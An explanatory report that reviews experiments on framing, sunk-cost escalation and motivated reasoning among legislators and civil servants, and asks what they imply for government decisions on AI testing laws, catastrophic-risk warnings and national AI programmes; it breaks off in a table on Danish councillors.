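# What experiments on officials' biases imply for government judgments of AI risk

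## The question and the reasoning it needs

Since the 1970s, psychologists have run experiments on how people's judgments stray from standards of consistency and accuracy. More recently, political scientists have given the same kinds of tasks to officials. In this report, "officials" means anyone who makes or directly advises on government decisions, including legislators, ministers, civil servants, military officers, diplomats and intelligence analysts. Many of them now have to make high-stakes decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) with little evidence. Whether the experiments support the conclusion that governments will misjudge AI in some predictable way depends on the kind of judgment involved. Three kinds matter here.

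Suppose a minister must decide whether to back a law that would stop companies from releasing their most capable AI models until outside testers have examined them. One adviser makes the race argument, that the country must develop AI fast because a rival would otherwise lead. Another makes the safety argument, that governments should slow or constrain development because the systems could cause severe harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of points on which AI researchers from many countries agree, contains a version of the safety argument based on national interest, that racing may hurt every country if it means cutting corners on risk management.

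A catastrophic AI warning is a claim that AI has some chance, often put low, of causing mass death or permanent loss of human control. Suppose a security adviser tells a legislator that there is a 1 in 100 chance that a coming class of models will help a small group build a biological weapon, and asks for an expensive screening scheme. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) lists bioweapon misuse, cyberattacks and loss of human control among the harms that worry people, and describes the effectiveness of the available remedies as uncertain. The legislator therefore has to guess both how likely the harm is and how much the scheme would reduce it.

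The remaining judgment is about funding national AI programmes, which are large state-funded or state-sponsored efforts to build AI computing capacity, models or industry. For example, the managers of a public computing centre might have spent 600 million of a planned 1 billion, attracted few users, and now be asking the finance ministry for the other 400 million.

### What counts as a bias

Experimenters use "bias" in a wider sense than ordinary speech, where a biased official is one who favours a side. *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (Gigerenzer, 2018) defines a bias as a systematic gap between what a person or group judges, on average, and a true value or norm. Identifying a bias therefore requires a standard to compare the judgment with. If half a ministry overestimates a risk and the other half underestimates it by as much, the officials are all wrong, but the ministry as a group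 has no bias.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly defends much the same definition, but a review of his *Bias* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that it is too broad. A basketball referee who misapplies a rule in the same way to both teams departs systematically from the rules, yet few people would call that referee biased. The objection seems fair as a point about the English word. But we need the wider sense to describe the experiments, because an official who keeps funding a failing project may not be favouring anyone.

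The experiments on officials concern four effects, each with its own standard.

The standard for framing is invariance. As Tversky and Kahneman put it in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), different representations of one choice problem should yield the same preference. Equivalence framing tests this by describing the same outcomes in two ways, such as lives saved or lives lost. The usual effect is that people prefer a sure thing when the wording is about gains and are readier to gamble when it is about losses. (Emphasis framing, which stresses different considerations about one issue, is another matter. Its messages differ in content, so a reader who responds differently to them has broken no rule of consistency. The race argument and the safety argument differ in this way.)

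Escalation of commitment means continuing a failing course because of what one has already spent on it, when future costs and benefits don't justify continuing. The standard is that sunk costs, meaning money or effort that can't be recovered, should not affect the decision. The ministry should spend another 400 million on the computing centre if that would bring benefits worth 500 million, but not if it would bring benefits worth only 300 million. The 600 million already spent should not matter in either case, and continuing to fund a disappointing programme can be sensible.

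Motivated reasoning is judging evidence by whether it supports a conclusion one already favours. It is not even-handed, because studies of equal quality should count equally whether their results are welcome or unwelcome.

Overconfidence is a failure of calibration, the match between the probabilities people give to claims and how often those claims prove true. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, describes the usual test. People answer many questions, such as whether Hyderabad or Islamabad has more inhabitants, and say how sure they are of each answer. If someone is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence will be right. The test needs many answers, so it is hard to apply to warnings of AI catastrophe. If an adviser puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, neither a catastrophe nor its absence would refute that estimate.

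None of these standards determines the right AI policy, so an official's choice of policy does not by itself show bias or sound reasoning. A minister who wants faster development may think the rival is close or the danger remote, or may care more about military strength than a critic does, and still be perfectly consistent. National interest doesn't determine the right policy either. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a model in which self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) instead of a race.

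Even the standards are disputed. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, argue that invariance binds a decision maker only on two conditions. Her preferences must be complete, meaning that for any two options she either prefers one or is exactly indifferent, and the two descriptions must carry the same information relevant to the choice. The minister may fail the first condition. If she values both national strength and safety but has never settled how much of one she would give up for the other, she may have no ranking of the options. Choosing differently under different wordings then need not make either choice wrong. The second condition can fail too, because an adviser who says "a 10% chance of disaster" rather than "a 90% chance of safety" may be revealing that he is worried, and a listener has reason to take that into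 account. Tversky and Kahneman disagree, arguing that nobody can defend such reversals on normative grounds.

McKenzie and colleagues seem to me to repeat an all-too-familiar criticism of a rule that most theorists accept, but their argument has force where values conflict, as racing and safety do.

 

Most theorists accept invariance, the principle that a choice should not depend on how the options are described. The case against it is strongest where values conflict, as they do between racing and safety. Whichever side is right, if a choice depends on wording, whoever drafts the briefing influences the outcome, even if no one has made an error. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) advises people who brief governments to say that a risk has a 10% chance of happening, because "90% safe" may encourage risk-taking. This is advice to choose a frame, which is unavoidable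 because every briefing has to be worded somehow.

### How an experiment detects one

Watching one official make one decision cannot reveal a framing effect, because nobody knows what she would have decided if the memo had been worded differently. Experimenters address this by randomly assigning participants to read different versions. With enough participants, the groups will be alike in party, age, temperament and everything else, so a difference in their answers larger than chance would produce must come from what they read. This difference is called the treatment effect. If 60 of 100 officials choose the cautious option after reading one version, and 40 of 100 do after reading the other, the treatment effect is 20 percentage points. It doesn't show which officials the wording swayed, or whether 60 or 40 is nearer the right answer.

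Most of these studies are vignette experiments, in which participants read a short hypothetical scenario with one detail varied at random. In the best-known example, the United States is preparing for a disease that will kill 600 people if nothing is done. Some participants choose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Others choose between the certain death of 400 people and a one-in-three chance that nobody dies. Both groups face the same two options, and each option saves 200 lives on average.

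*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) applies the method to the use of AI in tax, welfare and bail decisions, with members of the public as participants. Some participants read only about the benefits of using AI, while others also read a paragraph on how people may be unable to fully contest its decisions. This is emphasis framing, and a reader who becomes less favourable to AI after the extra paragraph has responded to extra information.

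A treatment effect near zero is harder to interpret than a large one. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, point out that participants often pay little attention, and that a text may fail to change the belief it is meant to change. If a treatment affects neither officials nor citizens, we learn very little about whether the two groups think alike.

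### Why officials need their own studies

Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor complained in *The Cognitive Revolution and the Political Psychology of Elite Decision Making* (2013) that nearly all the relevant experiments used university students, although political elites make most of the pivotal decisions. They expected experience to help with some things, such as strategic bargaining, but also to breed overconfidence. The way elites are selected could also help or hurt. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave decision tasks to sitting politicians in three countries for *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2017). They noted that much political science assumes politicians are more strategic than their voters, while other work suggests that the personalities of people who seek office, and the settings they then work in, make departures from rational choice worse.

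Officials also answer to other people. Dietrich, Hardt and Swedlund (2021), in *How to Make Elite Experiments Work in International Relations*, mention legislators who need re-election and ambassadors who negotiate under instructions from their capitals. They are sceptical of the cheaper option of asking students to imagine themselves advising a president, because students have never faced such a decision and know little about it. Even with real officials, a result from one country's parliament may not hold in another's.

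Officials are hard to recruit for experiments because there are few of them, they are busy, and their staff keep researchers away. *Conducting quantitative studies with the participation of political elites* (Vis and Stolwijk, 2020) reports response rates from 10% in some surveys of American legislators to 90% in a few studies of members of parliament. A low rate doesn't bias the results if the people who answer resemble those who don't. Researchers can rarely study presidents and prime ministers, so they study advisers, diplomats and ordinary legislators instead.

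### From an experiment to a prediction about AI

Transfer is the step from an effect found in an experiment to a prediction about real decisions. McKenzie and colleagues borrow a useful distinction here between errors, which violate a norm on materials that an experimenter built, and mistakes, which have consequences in natural conditions. Errors do not imply mistakes. For an experiment to support a prediction about AI policy, five things have to be true:

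1. The effect is real. It recurs when other researchers look for it, and the standard it violates is a sound one.
2. Officials show it.
3. The AI decision has the same structure as the experimental task.
4. The effect survives institutions, including staff work, committees, budget reviews and votes.
5. It points in a known direction, such as towards faster development or towards more spending.

These requirements compound. Someone who gives each an 80% chance, assuming that the ones before it hold, ends up with 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%, for the whole prediction. (The 80% is arbitrary, and a reader may well want to go higher on some links and much lower on others.)

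It is hard for an experiment to match the structure of a real judgment about AI risk. The disease vignette gives every outcome and every probability. Gigerenzer reserves the word "uncertainty" for situations in which nobody knows, or could know, all the possible future states and their consequences, and much of AI policy looks like that. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) suggests that officials break an AI risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence, and examine the people and institutions around a model as well as the model itself. This is a different task from choosing between two programmes on a screen. Transfer can fail for many other reasons, but this difference is enough to show that a robust laboratory effect is, by itself, little evidence of how officials judge AI risk.

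The requirement that people most easily overlook is knowing which way a bias would push a decision. Suppose that loss wording does make officials readier to gamble, and that a briefing warns of losing the lead to a rival. The effect then predicts opposite policies depending on which option an official sees as the gamble. An official who fears accidents will see it as racing, while one who fears the rival will see it as slowing down. Overconfidence has a similar problem, since it could lead one official to dismiss a warning of AI catastrophe and another to treat the catastrophe as certain. Escalation of commitment has a clearer direction because, where it occurs, it pushes towards paying for the computing centre.

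No experiment so far tests the whole chain, though some come near it. In late 2021, the co-directors of Purdue University's Governance and Responsible AI Lab studied how policy narratives about AI affect US state legislators, as they describe in LSE's *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) put scenarios about automated nuclear systems to 117 British members of parliament. Both studies involve real officials and a question about AI, but neither follows an effect through to a government's decision. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned readings on AI safety, a subject close to catastrophic warnings, but the readers were AI experts rather than officials. Researchers also still know little about what policymakers consider when they legislate on AI, according to *Regulating AI*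 (2026), which analyses reports from US state AI committees. It is hard to imagine a government agreeing to a full test, which would have to randomly vary the wording of real briefings among officials facing a real AI decision, then follow that decision through committee and vote.

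## Choice problems put to sitting legislators

Few researchers have put textbook choice problems to people who hold national office. Sheffer and colleagues gave such problems to incumbents in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and to citizens of those countries for comparison. Their results support a prediction about wording fairly well, but they support a prediction about failing programmes much less well than the paper's summary suggests.

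*This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (Good Authority, 2018), written by two of the researchers, describes the procedure. Interviewers met each legislator for about an hour and had them complete the tasks on a tablet or laptop, while citizens answered online. The team did this in two rounds, in 2014 and 2015. According to the supporting materials for *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, the first round included 85 of 100 Flemish legislators, but only 43 of Canada's 308 members of parliament and 36 of Israel's 120. Conservatives held 54% of the Canadian seats but made up about a third of the Canadian sample. The Flemish sample is therefore close to a census, while the Canadian and Israeli results depend more on who agreed to take part.

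### The disease problem

The first round used the disease problem, a choice between a sure option and a gamble with 600 lives at stake. The wording is in the online appendix to Sheffer and Loewen's *Electoral Confidence, Overconfidence, and Risky Behavior* (2019). In one Canadian version, the participant sits on a Health Committee that has to vote on the two programmes. Some legislators read how many people each programme would save, and others read how many would die. The gamble has a 33% chance of the good outcome and a 66% chance of the bad one, instead of the original one third and two thirds.

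(The rounding makes the two versions slightly unequal. A 33% chance of saving 600 people saves 198 on average, two fewer than the sure option. A 66% chance of 600 deaths comes to 396 deaths, four fewer than the sure option. Both differences lean the same way as the framing effect, but they are far too small to explain it.)

In all, 154 legislators and 1,557 citizens answered. The table gives the share who chose the gamble.

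| | Legislators, "saved" wording | Legislators, "die" wording | Citizens, "saved" wording | Citizens, "die" wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 41% | 83% | 32% | 74% |
| Canada | 34% | 79% | 37% | 72% |
| Israel | 53% | 69% | 39% | 66% |
| All three | 41% | 80% | 36% | 71% |

Changing the wording shifted legislators' choices by 39 points and citizens' by 35. With so few legislators, the four-point difference could easily be chance, so legislators appear to respond to the wording about as much as citizens do. The Israeli legislators seem less affected by the wording than the rest, but there were only 29 of them, and the margin of error on their 69% runs from 38% to 91%.

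Sheffer and colleagues also report that legislators gamble more often than citizens overall, 63% to 54%. Those figures come from a statistical model that corrects for uneven numbers of people reading each version. In the raw answers the gap is only about 57% to 53%, so the study is weak evidence that politicians are natural risk-takers.

The usual explanation for the switch is prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice under risk from the 1970s. *Prospect Theory and Political Decision Making* (Vieider and Vis, 2019) describes reference dependence as one of the theory's two central notions. People value an outcome as a change from some reference point rather than by the overall position it leaves them in. The "saved" wording encourages them to start from 600 deaths and count rescues as gains, while the "die" wording encourages them to start from no deaths and count each death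 as a loss.

The theory also uses a value function, a curve that converts each gain or loss into how good or bad it seems. The curve flattens in both directions away from the reference point, so the first hundred deaths seem worse than the sixth hundred. It is also steeper for losses than for gains, a property called loss aversion.

A square root gives a simple curve of this shape. Under the "saved" wording, the sure option is worth √200, or about 14.1, and the gamble is worth a third of √600, or about 8.2, so the sure option is better. Under the "die" wording, the sure option is worth −√400, or −20, and the gamble is worth two thirds of −√600, or about −16.3, so the gamble is better. The square root probably bends more sharply than most people's valuations, but any power below one produces the same two rankings.

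The bend in the curve leads legislators to gamble under the second wording. Loss aversion, the tendency for losses to count more than equal gains, doesn't explain the switch because it multiplies both loss figures by the same factor. Booij, van Praag and van de Kuilen (2009), in *A parametric analysis of prospect theory's functionals for the general population*, measured the curve in 1,935 members of the public and put that factor at 1.6. Multiplying by 1.6 gives −32 and about −26, so the gamble stays ahead by the same proportion. Booij and colleagues found that the curve bends for losses too, though they describe a milder curve than older methods had suggested.

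Other researchers have also found the effect in politicians, but its size varied considerably. In *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, Sheffer and Loewen (2019) gave a modified disease problem to 440 local politicians across the United States, and the gain and loss wordings again changed their choices. In *How politicians make decisions under risk*, Fatas, Neugebauer and Tamborero (2007) tested elected politicians on political and public issues and concluded that framing effects do not disappear with expertise. In an earlier version of the paper, though, they added that the politicians seemed more rational than students, as they were less cautious about gains and less willing to gamble over losses.

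Dutch politicians also showed somewhat less bias than their comparison groups. In *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, Linde and Vis (2017) gave members of the Dutch parliament decisions with real payoffs and hypothetical political scenarios. Expected utility theory ranks options by the value of their outcomes, weighted by probability. The members departed from it in the direction prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people did. *In "A League of Their Own?"* (Vis and Stolwijk) compared 211 elected Dutch councillors with 260 students. Moving from gains to losses raised the councillors' preference for the risky option by 17 points and the students' by 33.

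Politicians show these biases too, and whether they are less prone to them than other people seems to depend on the task, the country and the comparison group. There is little evidence that they are more prone to framing effects.

The civil servants who draft the briefings are no less susceptible to framing. In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) asked staff of the World Bank and the United Kingdom's Department for International Development (DFID) about a hypothetical disease that would infect 12,000 people. Of the roughly 1,300 who read the "saved" wording, 22% chose the gamble, compared with 65% of a similar number who read the "die" wording. Among the students in Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment, the figures were 28% and 78%. One weakness, which Banuri and colleagues acknowledge, is that their "saved" version leaves out the fact that the people the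 treatment doesn't save will die. Some readers may have assumed that most of them would recover.

Banuri and colleagues also tested whether discussion would reduce the effect of wording, at a staff retreat for DFID economists. Each of 81 economists answered alone in the morning, and most then answered again in pairs after a short discussion. The gap between the two wordings was 17 points in the morning, and discussion did not shrink it. Banuri and colleagues suspect this is because the problem has no correct answer for one partner to point out to the other. Both partners had also read the same wording, so neither could have noticed that the problem could be described another way.

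### The loan programme

For the second round, Sheffer and colleagues wrote a budget decision meant to tempt legislators into escalation. In the scenario, the government put $500 million into a small-business loan programme five years ago, expecting to recover the full amount. The programme is about to end and has returned only $450 million in one version and $300 million in the other. The department that runs it wants another $100 million to extend it for a year. Its officials project that the extra year will recover both the rest of the original investment and the new $100 million.

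Of 382 legislators, 84% voted to extend the programme, compared with 71% of 4,415 citizens. (The journal printed the wrong image for the graph of these results, and the team's later corrigendum replaces only that graph.) In Good Authority, Sheffer and Loewen write that politicians show "a significantly stronger pull toward the sunk-cost fallacy" than citizens do, and suggest that this can help explain why governments pursue obsolete infrastructure and escalate wars that are going badly.

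The experiment's own comparison does not support the sunk-cost account. If past losses made legislators more likely to support the extension, a larger loss should have raised support further. Instead, support was lower when the shortfall was $200 million than when it was $50 million, at 81% versus 86% among legislators and 70% versus 72% among citizens. Both differences are small enough to be chance.

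A bigger problem is that voting for the extension makes sense on the figures given. The government pays $100 million in both versions. It gets back $150 million in the version with the small shortfall and $300 million in the other, for profits of $50 million and $200 million. A legislator who believed the department but had never heard of the original $500 million should vote yes both times. If the projections are right, the shortfall is not a sunk cost, because the extension would recover it.

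A legislator might not believe the department. Suppose she thinks the plan will either work exactly as projected or lose the whole $100 million. With the small shortfall, she should vote yes if she gives the plan better than a two-in-three chance, since 100 divided by 150 is about 67%. With the large one, she needs only better than a one-in-three chance. A legislator who thinks the odds are even should therefore reject the first extension and accept the second. So even if support had risen with the size of the loss, the increase wouldn't have been evidence of escalation.

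The larger shortfall also gives her a reason to trust the department less, since officials who fell 40% short of their first forecast are less credible about the next one than officials who fell 10% short. Changing one number in the vignette therefore changed the past loss, the promised return and the credibility of the people promising it. These changes may have had no effect on the legislators, or they may have had opposite effects that cancelled out, and the design can't distinguish between these possibilities.

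No one read a version without a past loss either, so the results cannot show how many of the 84% would have backed a new programme that offered $150 million for $100 million, though it might well have been most of them.

None of this accounts for the gap between legislators and citizens, who read the same text. Legislators were more willing to give the department the money, by 16 points in Belgium, 15 in Canada and 6 in Israel, though the Israeli figure is less certain. They may trust departmental forecasts more, having spent years working with the people who write them, or they may have had more practice at this kind of calculation. They may also like government programmes more than their voters do, though the supporting materials offer some evidence that this isn't the full explanation. Among legislators sceptical of government intervention in the economy, 81% still voted to extend, compared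 with 87% of the others, and both figures are well above the citizens' 71%. Age and sex don't seem to account for much either, since matching citizens to legislators on both changed most of the study's comparisons between the two groups very little.

Trust in forecasts is perhaps the explanation most relevant to AI policy, though the experiment did not test it. If legislators are inclined to believe a ministry's projections, they will tend to overfund a weak national AI programme from its first year, before there are any sunk costs. The remedy would be independent forecasts, and telling legislators to ignore past spending would do little good.

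### The status quo and the next election

A third task gives a cleaner result than the loan programme. Legislators and citizens chose between two economic plans, one with 3% growth and a 3% budget deficit, the other with 5% growth and a 5% deficit. The researchers decided at random which plan to present as the existing policy. People tended to prefer whichever plan was presented that way, with 67% of 377 legislators and 64% of 4,375 citizens choosing it.

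When the researchers presented the 3% plan as existing policy, 69% of legislators and 68% of citizens chose it. When they presented it as the alternative, those shares fell to 34% and 40%, drops of 35 and 28 points. Sheffer and colleagues conclude that politicians prefer the status quo more strongly than citizens do, based on an overall gap of only three points in how often the two groups kept the existing plan. The gap comes mostly from Canada, where 76% of legislators and 60% of citizens kept it. In Belgium the two groups were nearly the same. Some preference for existing policy is reasonable, because changing course usually has drawbacks that a two-line description leaves out.

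Outsiders can see which AI policy is in force in a country, so they can tell which way this effect should push. A legislature that already requires outside testing of AI models before release should be inclined to keep the requirement, and one that doesn't should be inclined not to add it. Likewise, a national AI programme with a budget line has an advantage over one that a minister has only proposed. Whether the effect favours racing or caution therefore depends on the policies a country already has.

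(The remaining task asked how much money it would take to make people wait. Legislators could have $10 million for a community centre in six months or a larger sum in two years. On average they held out for $14.3 million, and citizens for $14.6 million, which is no real difference.)

In each of the three experiments described so far, the team also varied how accountable participants would be for their choice. In the loan vignette, half the legislators read that an election was a month away and that reporters were asking how they would vote. In the disease problem, the high-accountability version placed the outbreak in the legislator's own country and put her on the committee, while the low-accountability version placed it in Germany. These two versions therefore differ in whose lives are at stake as well as in accountability.

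The extra scrutiny had no clear effect on legislators. The share choosing the gamble fell from 60% to 54%, the share extending the loan programme from 86% to 81%, and the share keeping the status quo from 70% to 65%, but each of these differences could be due to chance. Among Belgian legislators, the share choosing the gamble fell from 65% to 45%, while among Canadians it rose from 52% to 68%.

Sheffer and Loewen found a different result among 440 American local politicians. Reminding them of the public nature of the task and its electoral consequences made them significantly more willing to gamble, but only if they intended to run again. The larger sample and the split by ambition are both improvements, and the group of European, Canadian and Israeli legislators may include enough people leaving politics to hide a similar pattern. It remains unclear whether an approaching election would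 make a legislator bolder about AI, since one study found an effect among some politicians and the other found nothing consistent.

### Racing and safety as rival losses

Race and safety arguments, being emphasis frames, do not resemble the two wordings of the disease problem. A legislator who reads that a programme will save 200 of 600 people can work out that 400 will die, but nobody can work out from "a rival may overtake us" that "these systems may cause severe harm". (In practice a minister will usually hear both arguments, whereas each participant in the disease experiments read only one wording.)

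Both arguments are about possible losses. The race argument is about losing a lead, and the safety argument is about losing lives or control. If talk of losses makes people more willing to gamble, both arguments should have that effect, whichever policy the listener sees as the gamble.

For the proposed law on testing AI models before release, suppose that the country is 12 months ahead of its rival and has had no serious AI accidents. (All the numbers here are invented.) The law would slow developers down and cut the lead to 6 months. It would have an even chance of preventing accidents entirely, but otherwise developers would move their work out of the testers' reach and there would be 12 accidents a year. Without the law there would be 6 accidents a year, and an even chance that the public reaction would shut the industry down and wipe out the lead.

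| | Lead over the rival | Serious accidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| Testing law | 6 months | 0 or 12, at even odds |
| No testing law | 12 months or none, at even odds | 6 |

Both policies have the same average result, a lead of 6 months and 6 accidents a year. Suppose an official thinks mainly about the lead and measures losses from the country's current 12-month lead. To her, the law means a certain loss of 6 months, and going without it means an even chance of losing 12 months or nothing. By the square-root rule, the certain loss is worth −√6, or about −2.4, and the gamble is worth half of −√12, or about −1.7. She therefore prefers the gamble and votes against the law.

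Her colleague thinks mainly about accidents and measures losses from today's record of no accidents. For him, the certain loss is 6 accidents a year without the law, and the gamble is the law, which has an even chance of resulting in 12 accidents or none. The numbers are the same as hers, so he too prefers the gamble and votes for the law. The two officials vote in opposite ways even though they have the same facts and the same bias.

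Changing the starting point can reverse an official's vote even if she still cares about the same thing. Suppose another official also thinks mainly about the lead, but has long assumed that the rival would catch up. She starts from no lead, so she sees the law as a certain gain of 6 months and having no law as an even chance of gaining 12 months or nothing. People tend to prefer a sure gain to a gamble, so she votes for the law.

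Anyone who knows how an official voted can therefore find a reference point that makes the vote look like a product of framing. Prospect theory can predict a vote on AI only if someone measures the reference point beforehand, for example by asking officials what outcome they would regard as breaking even. Linde and Vis's results suggest that the answer may have little to do with AI. When their scenarios gave Dutch members of parliament two possible reference points, electoral support appeared to matter more than policy. Such a legislator may measure gains and losses from her party's standing in the polls, so predicting her vote would require knowing how she thinks each policy would affect that standing.

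The disease result applies more directly to the wording of a single argument. An adviser briefing an official on the testing law could say that the country would keep 6 months of its 12-month lead, or that it would lose 6 months of it. The two descriptions are equivalent. If the official sees going without the law as the gamble, the experiments predict more support for the law when the adviser describes what the country would keep. But this prediction applies only when there is a sure option, a gamble and agreed numbers for both, and few AI briefings can include all three.

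Warnings of unlikely catastrophe are even less like the disease problem, because the gamble in that problem goes wrong two times in three, while a warning of AI catastrophe often concerns a chance of a few per cent or less. Prospect theory predicts caution about small chances of large losses, because it holds that people overweight small probabilities. This is how the theory explains why someone might gamble to escape a likely loss and also insure her house against fire. So it would be a mistake to cite the 80% of legislators who gambled under the "die" wording as evidence that legislators will gamble on a 1 in 100 disaster.

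There is some evidence that legislators are less prone than others to overweight small chances. Vis and Stolwijk report this about the Dutch members of parliament in Linde and Vis's experiment, which compared them with students. If the difference holds for AI, a legislator who hears of a 1% risk will treat it as closer to 1% than her voters would, and may seem complacent to them even though she is better calibrated. Lotteries played by one country's parliamentarians are limited evidence for this, but the finding does go against the common assumption that politicians' biases must make them neglect such warnings.

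Vis and Stolwijk's own experiment is more worrying, because it concerns the size of a problem. They asked the councillors how important it was to deal with a group of people causing a nuisance, and how much money to spend on it. Councillors gave much the same answers whether the group had 23 members or 53, although they agreed, when asked, that the budgets ought to differ. The students' answers did vary with the size of the group. An official who responded as the councillors did might treat a disaster that would kill a million people much like one that would kill ten thousand. However, a few dozen local troublemakers are very different from an AI catastrophe, and councillors who set budgets all the time may have a usual amount they spend on nuisance, which they could not have for AI catastrophes.

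### What a fair sunk-cost test would hold fixed

A test on World Bank staff used a scenario closer to a failing programme than the loan vignette. Participants imagined leading a five-year, $500 million forest conservation programme, according to IGC's *Focusing behavioural economics on development professionals*. The World Bank's *Policy professionals can't defeat their own biases* (2018) adds that, in the scenario, policy changes had made the project unlikely to achieve any results. On average, staff who read that 30% of the money had been spent gave a 40% likelihood that they would spend the rest, compared with 49% for staff who read that 70% had been spent.

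This time willingness to continue did rise with past spending, and the programme had poor prospects, so the result looks more like real escalation. Unfortunately the remaining bill changed too. With 30% spent there was $350 million still to pay, and with 70% spent only $150 million. Paying $150 million for a slim chance of success is a better bargain than paying $350 million for the same slim chance, and somebody who thought only about the future should have been more willing to continue in the second case. The nine-point rise may be partly escalation, but nobody can say how much of it. (Among a small group of DFID staff who later discussed the question in pairs, the effect vanished.)

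A vignette about a national AI programme could avoid these problems. Suppose that finishing the half-built public computing centre would cost 400 million and bring benefits worth only 300 million, so that a vote to continue is a mistake. Some legislators would read that the government has already spent 100 million, others that it has spent 600 million, and a third group would decide whether to start a new centre at a cost of 400 million. Everything that bears on the future would have to be the same for all three groups: the remaining cost, the expected benefits, the opening date, the penalty for cancelling and the ministry's other possible uses for the money.

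It is hard to vary past spending without also changing what legislators expect from the project. Legislators who read that a centre has spent 600 million may infer that its managers are incompetent, or that it is nearly finished. The vignette would need to give an innocent reason for the difference in spending, such as land prices, and attribute the forecast of benefits to the same outside auditor each time. AI programmes are harder to test because money spent on them buys chips, trained staff and data, which make finishing the job more worthwhile. A legislator who votes to continue because the government already has the chips isn't honouring a sunk cost. Each version would therefore have to leave the government with the same equipment and staff, which is awkward to arrange for a centre that doesn't exist yet. The experimenter might have to say that the new project would receive its machines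 from another agency.

A legislator who approved the first 600 million may expect voters to blame her at the next election if the centre closes. For her, that blame is a future consequence of closing it, even though it does the country no harm. An experimenter could separate fear of blame from escalation by randomly varying whether the legislator's own party or its opponents started the programme. If support for continuing then rose with past spending under both parties, the rise would be hard to explain except as escalation. If it rose only when the legislator's own party had started the programme, fear of blame would be the likelier cause, and a ministry worried about wasting money on AI would do better to change who reviews its programmes than to teach officials about sunk costs.

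## Experiments on how politicians read evidence

In the disease problem and the loan vignette, legislators receive the facts and only have to make a decision. An official who receives a warning about AI must first judge what the evidence shows, and her existing views may bias that judgment. To detect this bias, researchers need evidence that can be misread, because two legislators can draw opposite conclusions from the same report on AI and biological weapons without either necessarily making a mistake. Researchers usually give politicians a table of numbers with only one correct reading, decide at random whether that reading suits their politics, and compare how often they get it wrong in each case.

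### A table with one right answer

In late 2014, a research team emailed all 2,445 members of Denmark's city councils, and 954 took part in a survey. They first answered three questions about whether public bodies or private companies should provide public services, a long-running dispute in Danish politics. Later, some of them saw how many parents were satisfied and dissatisfied with each of two invented schools, and had to say which school did better. To answer correctly, they had to compare percentages rather than raw counts. For example, if one school has 450 satisfied parents and 150 dissatisfied ones, and the other has 210 and 40, the first has more satisfied parents but a lower share of them (75% compared with 84%). These counts are made up, but the percentages match the study's.

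A placebo group saw the schools labelled A and B. In such groups, 73% to 77% of councillors chose correctly, regardless of their views on privatisation. Other councillors saw the same numbers for a "public" and a "private" school, with the better-performing school chosen at random. Councillors near the ends of the attitude scale were right an estimated 84% to 98% of the time when the result favoured their side, but only 38% to 61% of the time when it went against them. A version about road maintenance gave similar results, though the difference in one of its two comparisons could be due to chance.

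Without the placebo group, the results could mean that people on one side of the dispute are worse at percentages. Councillors who liked the result also did better than those in the placebo group, who had no stake in it. Some of the councillors who liked the result probably got the right answer without doing the calculation.

A third experiment, on rehabilitation after injuries, tested whether more evidence helps councillors read results accurately. They saw results for one, three or five kinds of injury, and the same provider did better on every one, by about 83% to 75%. The team expected attitudes to matter less with more evidence, but they seemed to matter more. Where the private provider was better, the gap in accuracy between its keenest supporters and its keenest opponents grew from 28 points with one kind of injury to 50 points with five. The gap grew by about as much where the public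 provider was better, though that increase could be due to chance.

Nearly all of the growth came from councillors who liked the result, whose accuracy rose from 77% to 92%. The others did about as badly as before. The experiment therefore suggests that extra facts don't help the people who most need them, but it is only weak evidence that facts backfire.

Outside knowledge of schools is a weak defence of the councillors' answers. Someone who has seen many good public schools may reasonably doubt a table in which the public school does worse, but the researchers had told everyone that the figures were fictitious and asked which school did better according to those figures. It would also be odd for outside knowledge to count for more as the table got longer. A more serious worry is that the councillors' answers had no consequences, and some may have treated the question as a chance to support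 their side.

Career officials did much better on the same kind of task. Migchelbrink, Raymaekers and colleagues (2024), in *Public officials' motivated reasoning and their interpretation of policy information*, repeated the Danish design with 438 policy staff of the Flemish government, who were asked to imagine writing advice on which provider to hire. When the table showed that the private provider was better, 10.8% misread it, and 5.5% did when the public provider was better. In the placebo groups, about 11% misread it. Telling the staff that politicians were strongly interested in the advice made no clear difference.

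Migchelbrink and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of motivated reasoning. The one significant result on attitudes came from comparing a labelled group with a placebo group. In the placebo group, support for public services was unexpectedly associated with more errors, which looks like chance. With about 110 people per group and so few mistakes, the study could easily have missed a modest bias. But its results make a bias as large as the Danish one look unlikely among these officials. It is unclear whether that is because of their training, their role or the wording of the task, since no politicians took the Flemish version.

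### Having to defend the answer

Politicians often have to explain themselves to people who disagree, and a second Danish study tested whether this makes them more careful. It surveyed 889 councillors in the same weeks as the first study, so many people were probably in both. This time the table was about elder care. Some participants learned beforehand that they would have to write an argument for their answer, to use in a discussion with someone who thought the other supplier was better. Danish citizens did the same tasks two years later. The table below gives the estimated share of correct answers.

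| | Most unwelcome result | Most welcome result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians, no argument required | 57% | 92% | 35 points |
| Politicians, argument required | 44% | 98% | 54 points |
| Citizens, no argument required | 32% | 83% | 51 points |
| Citizens, argument required | 47% | 81% | 34 points |

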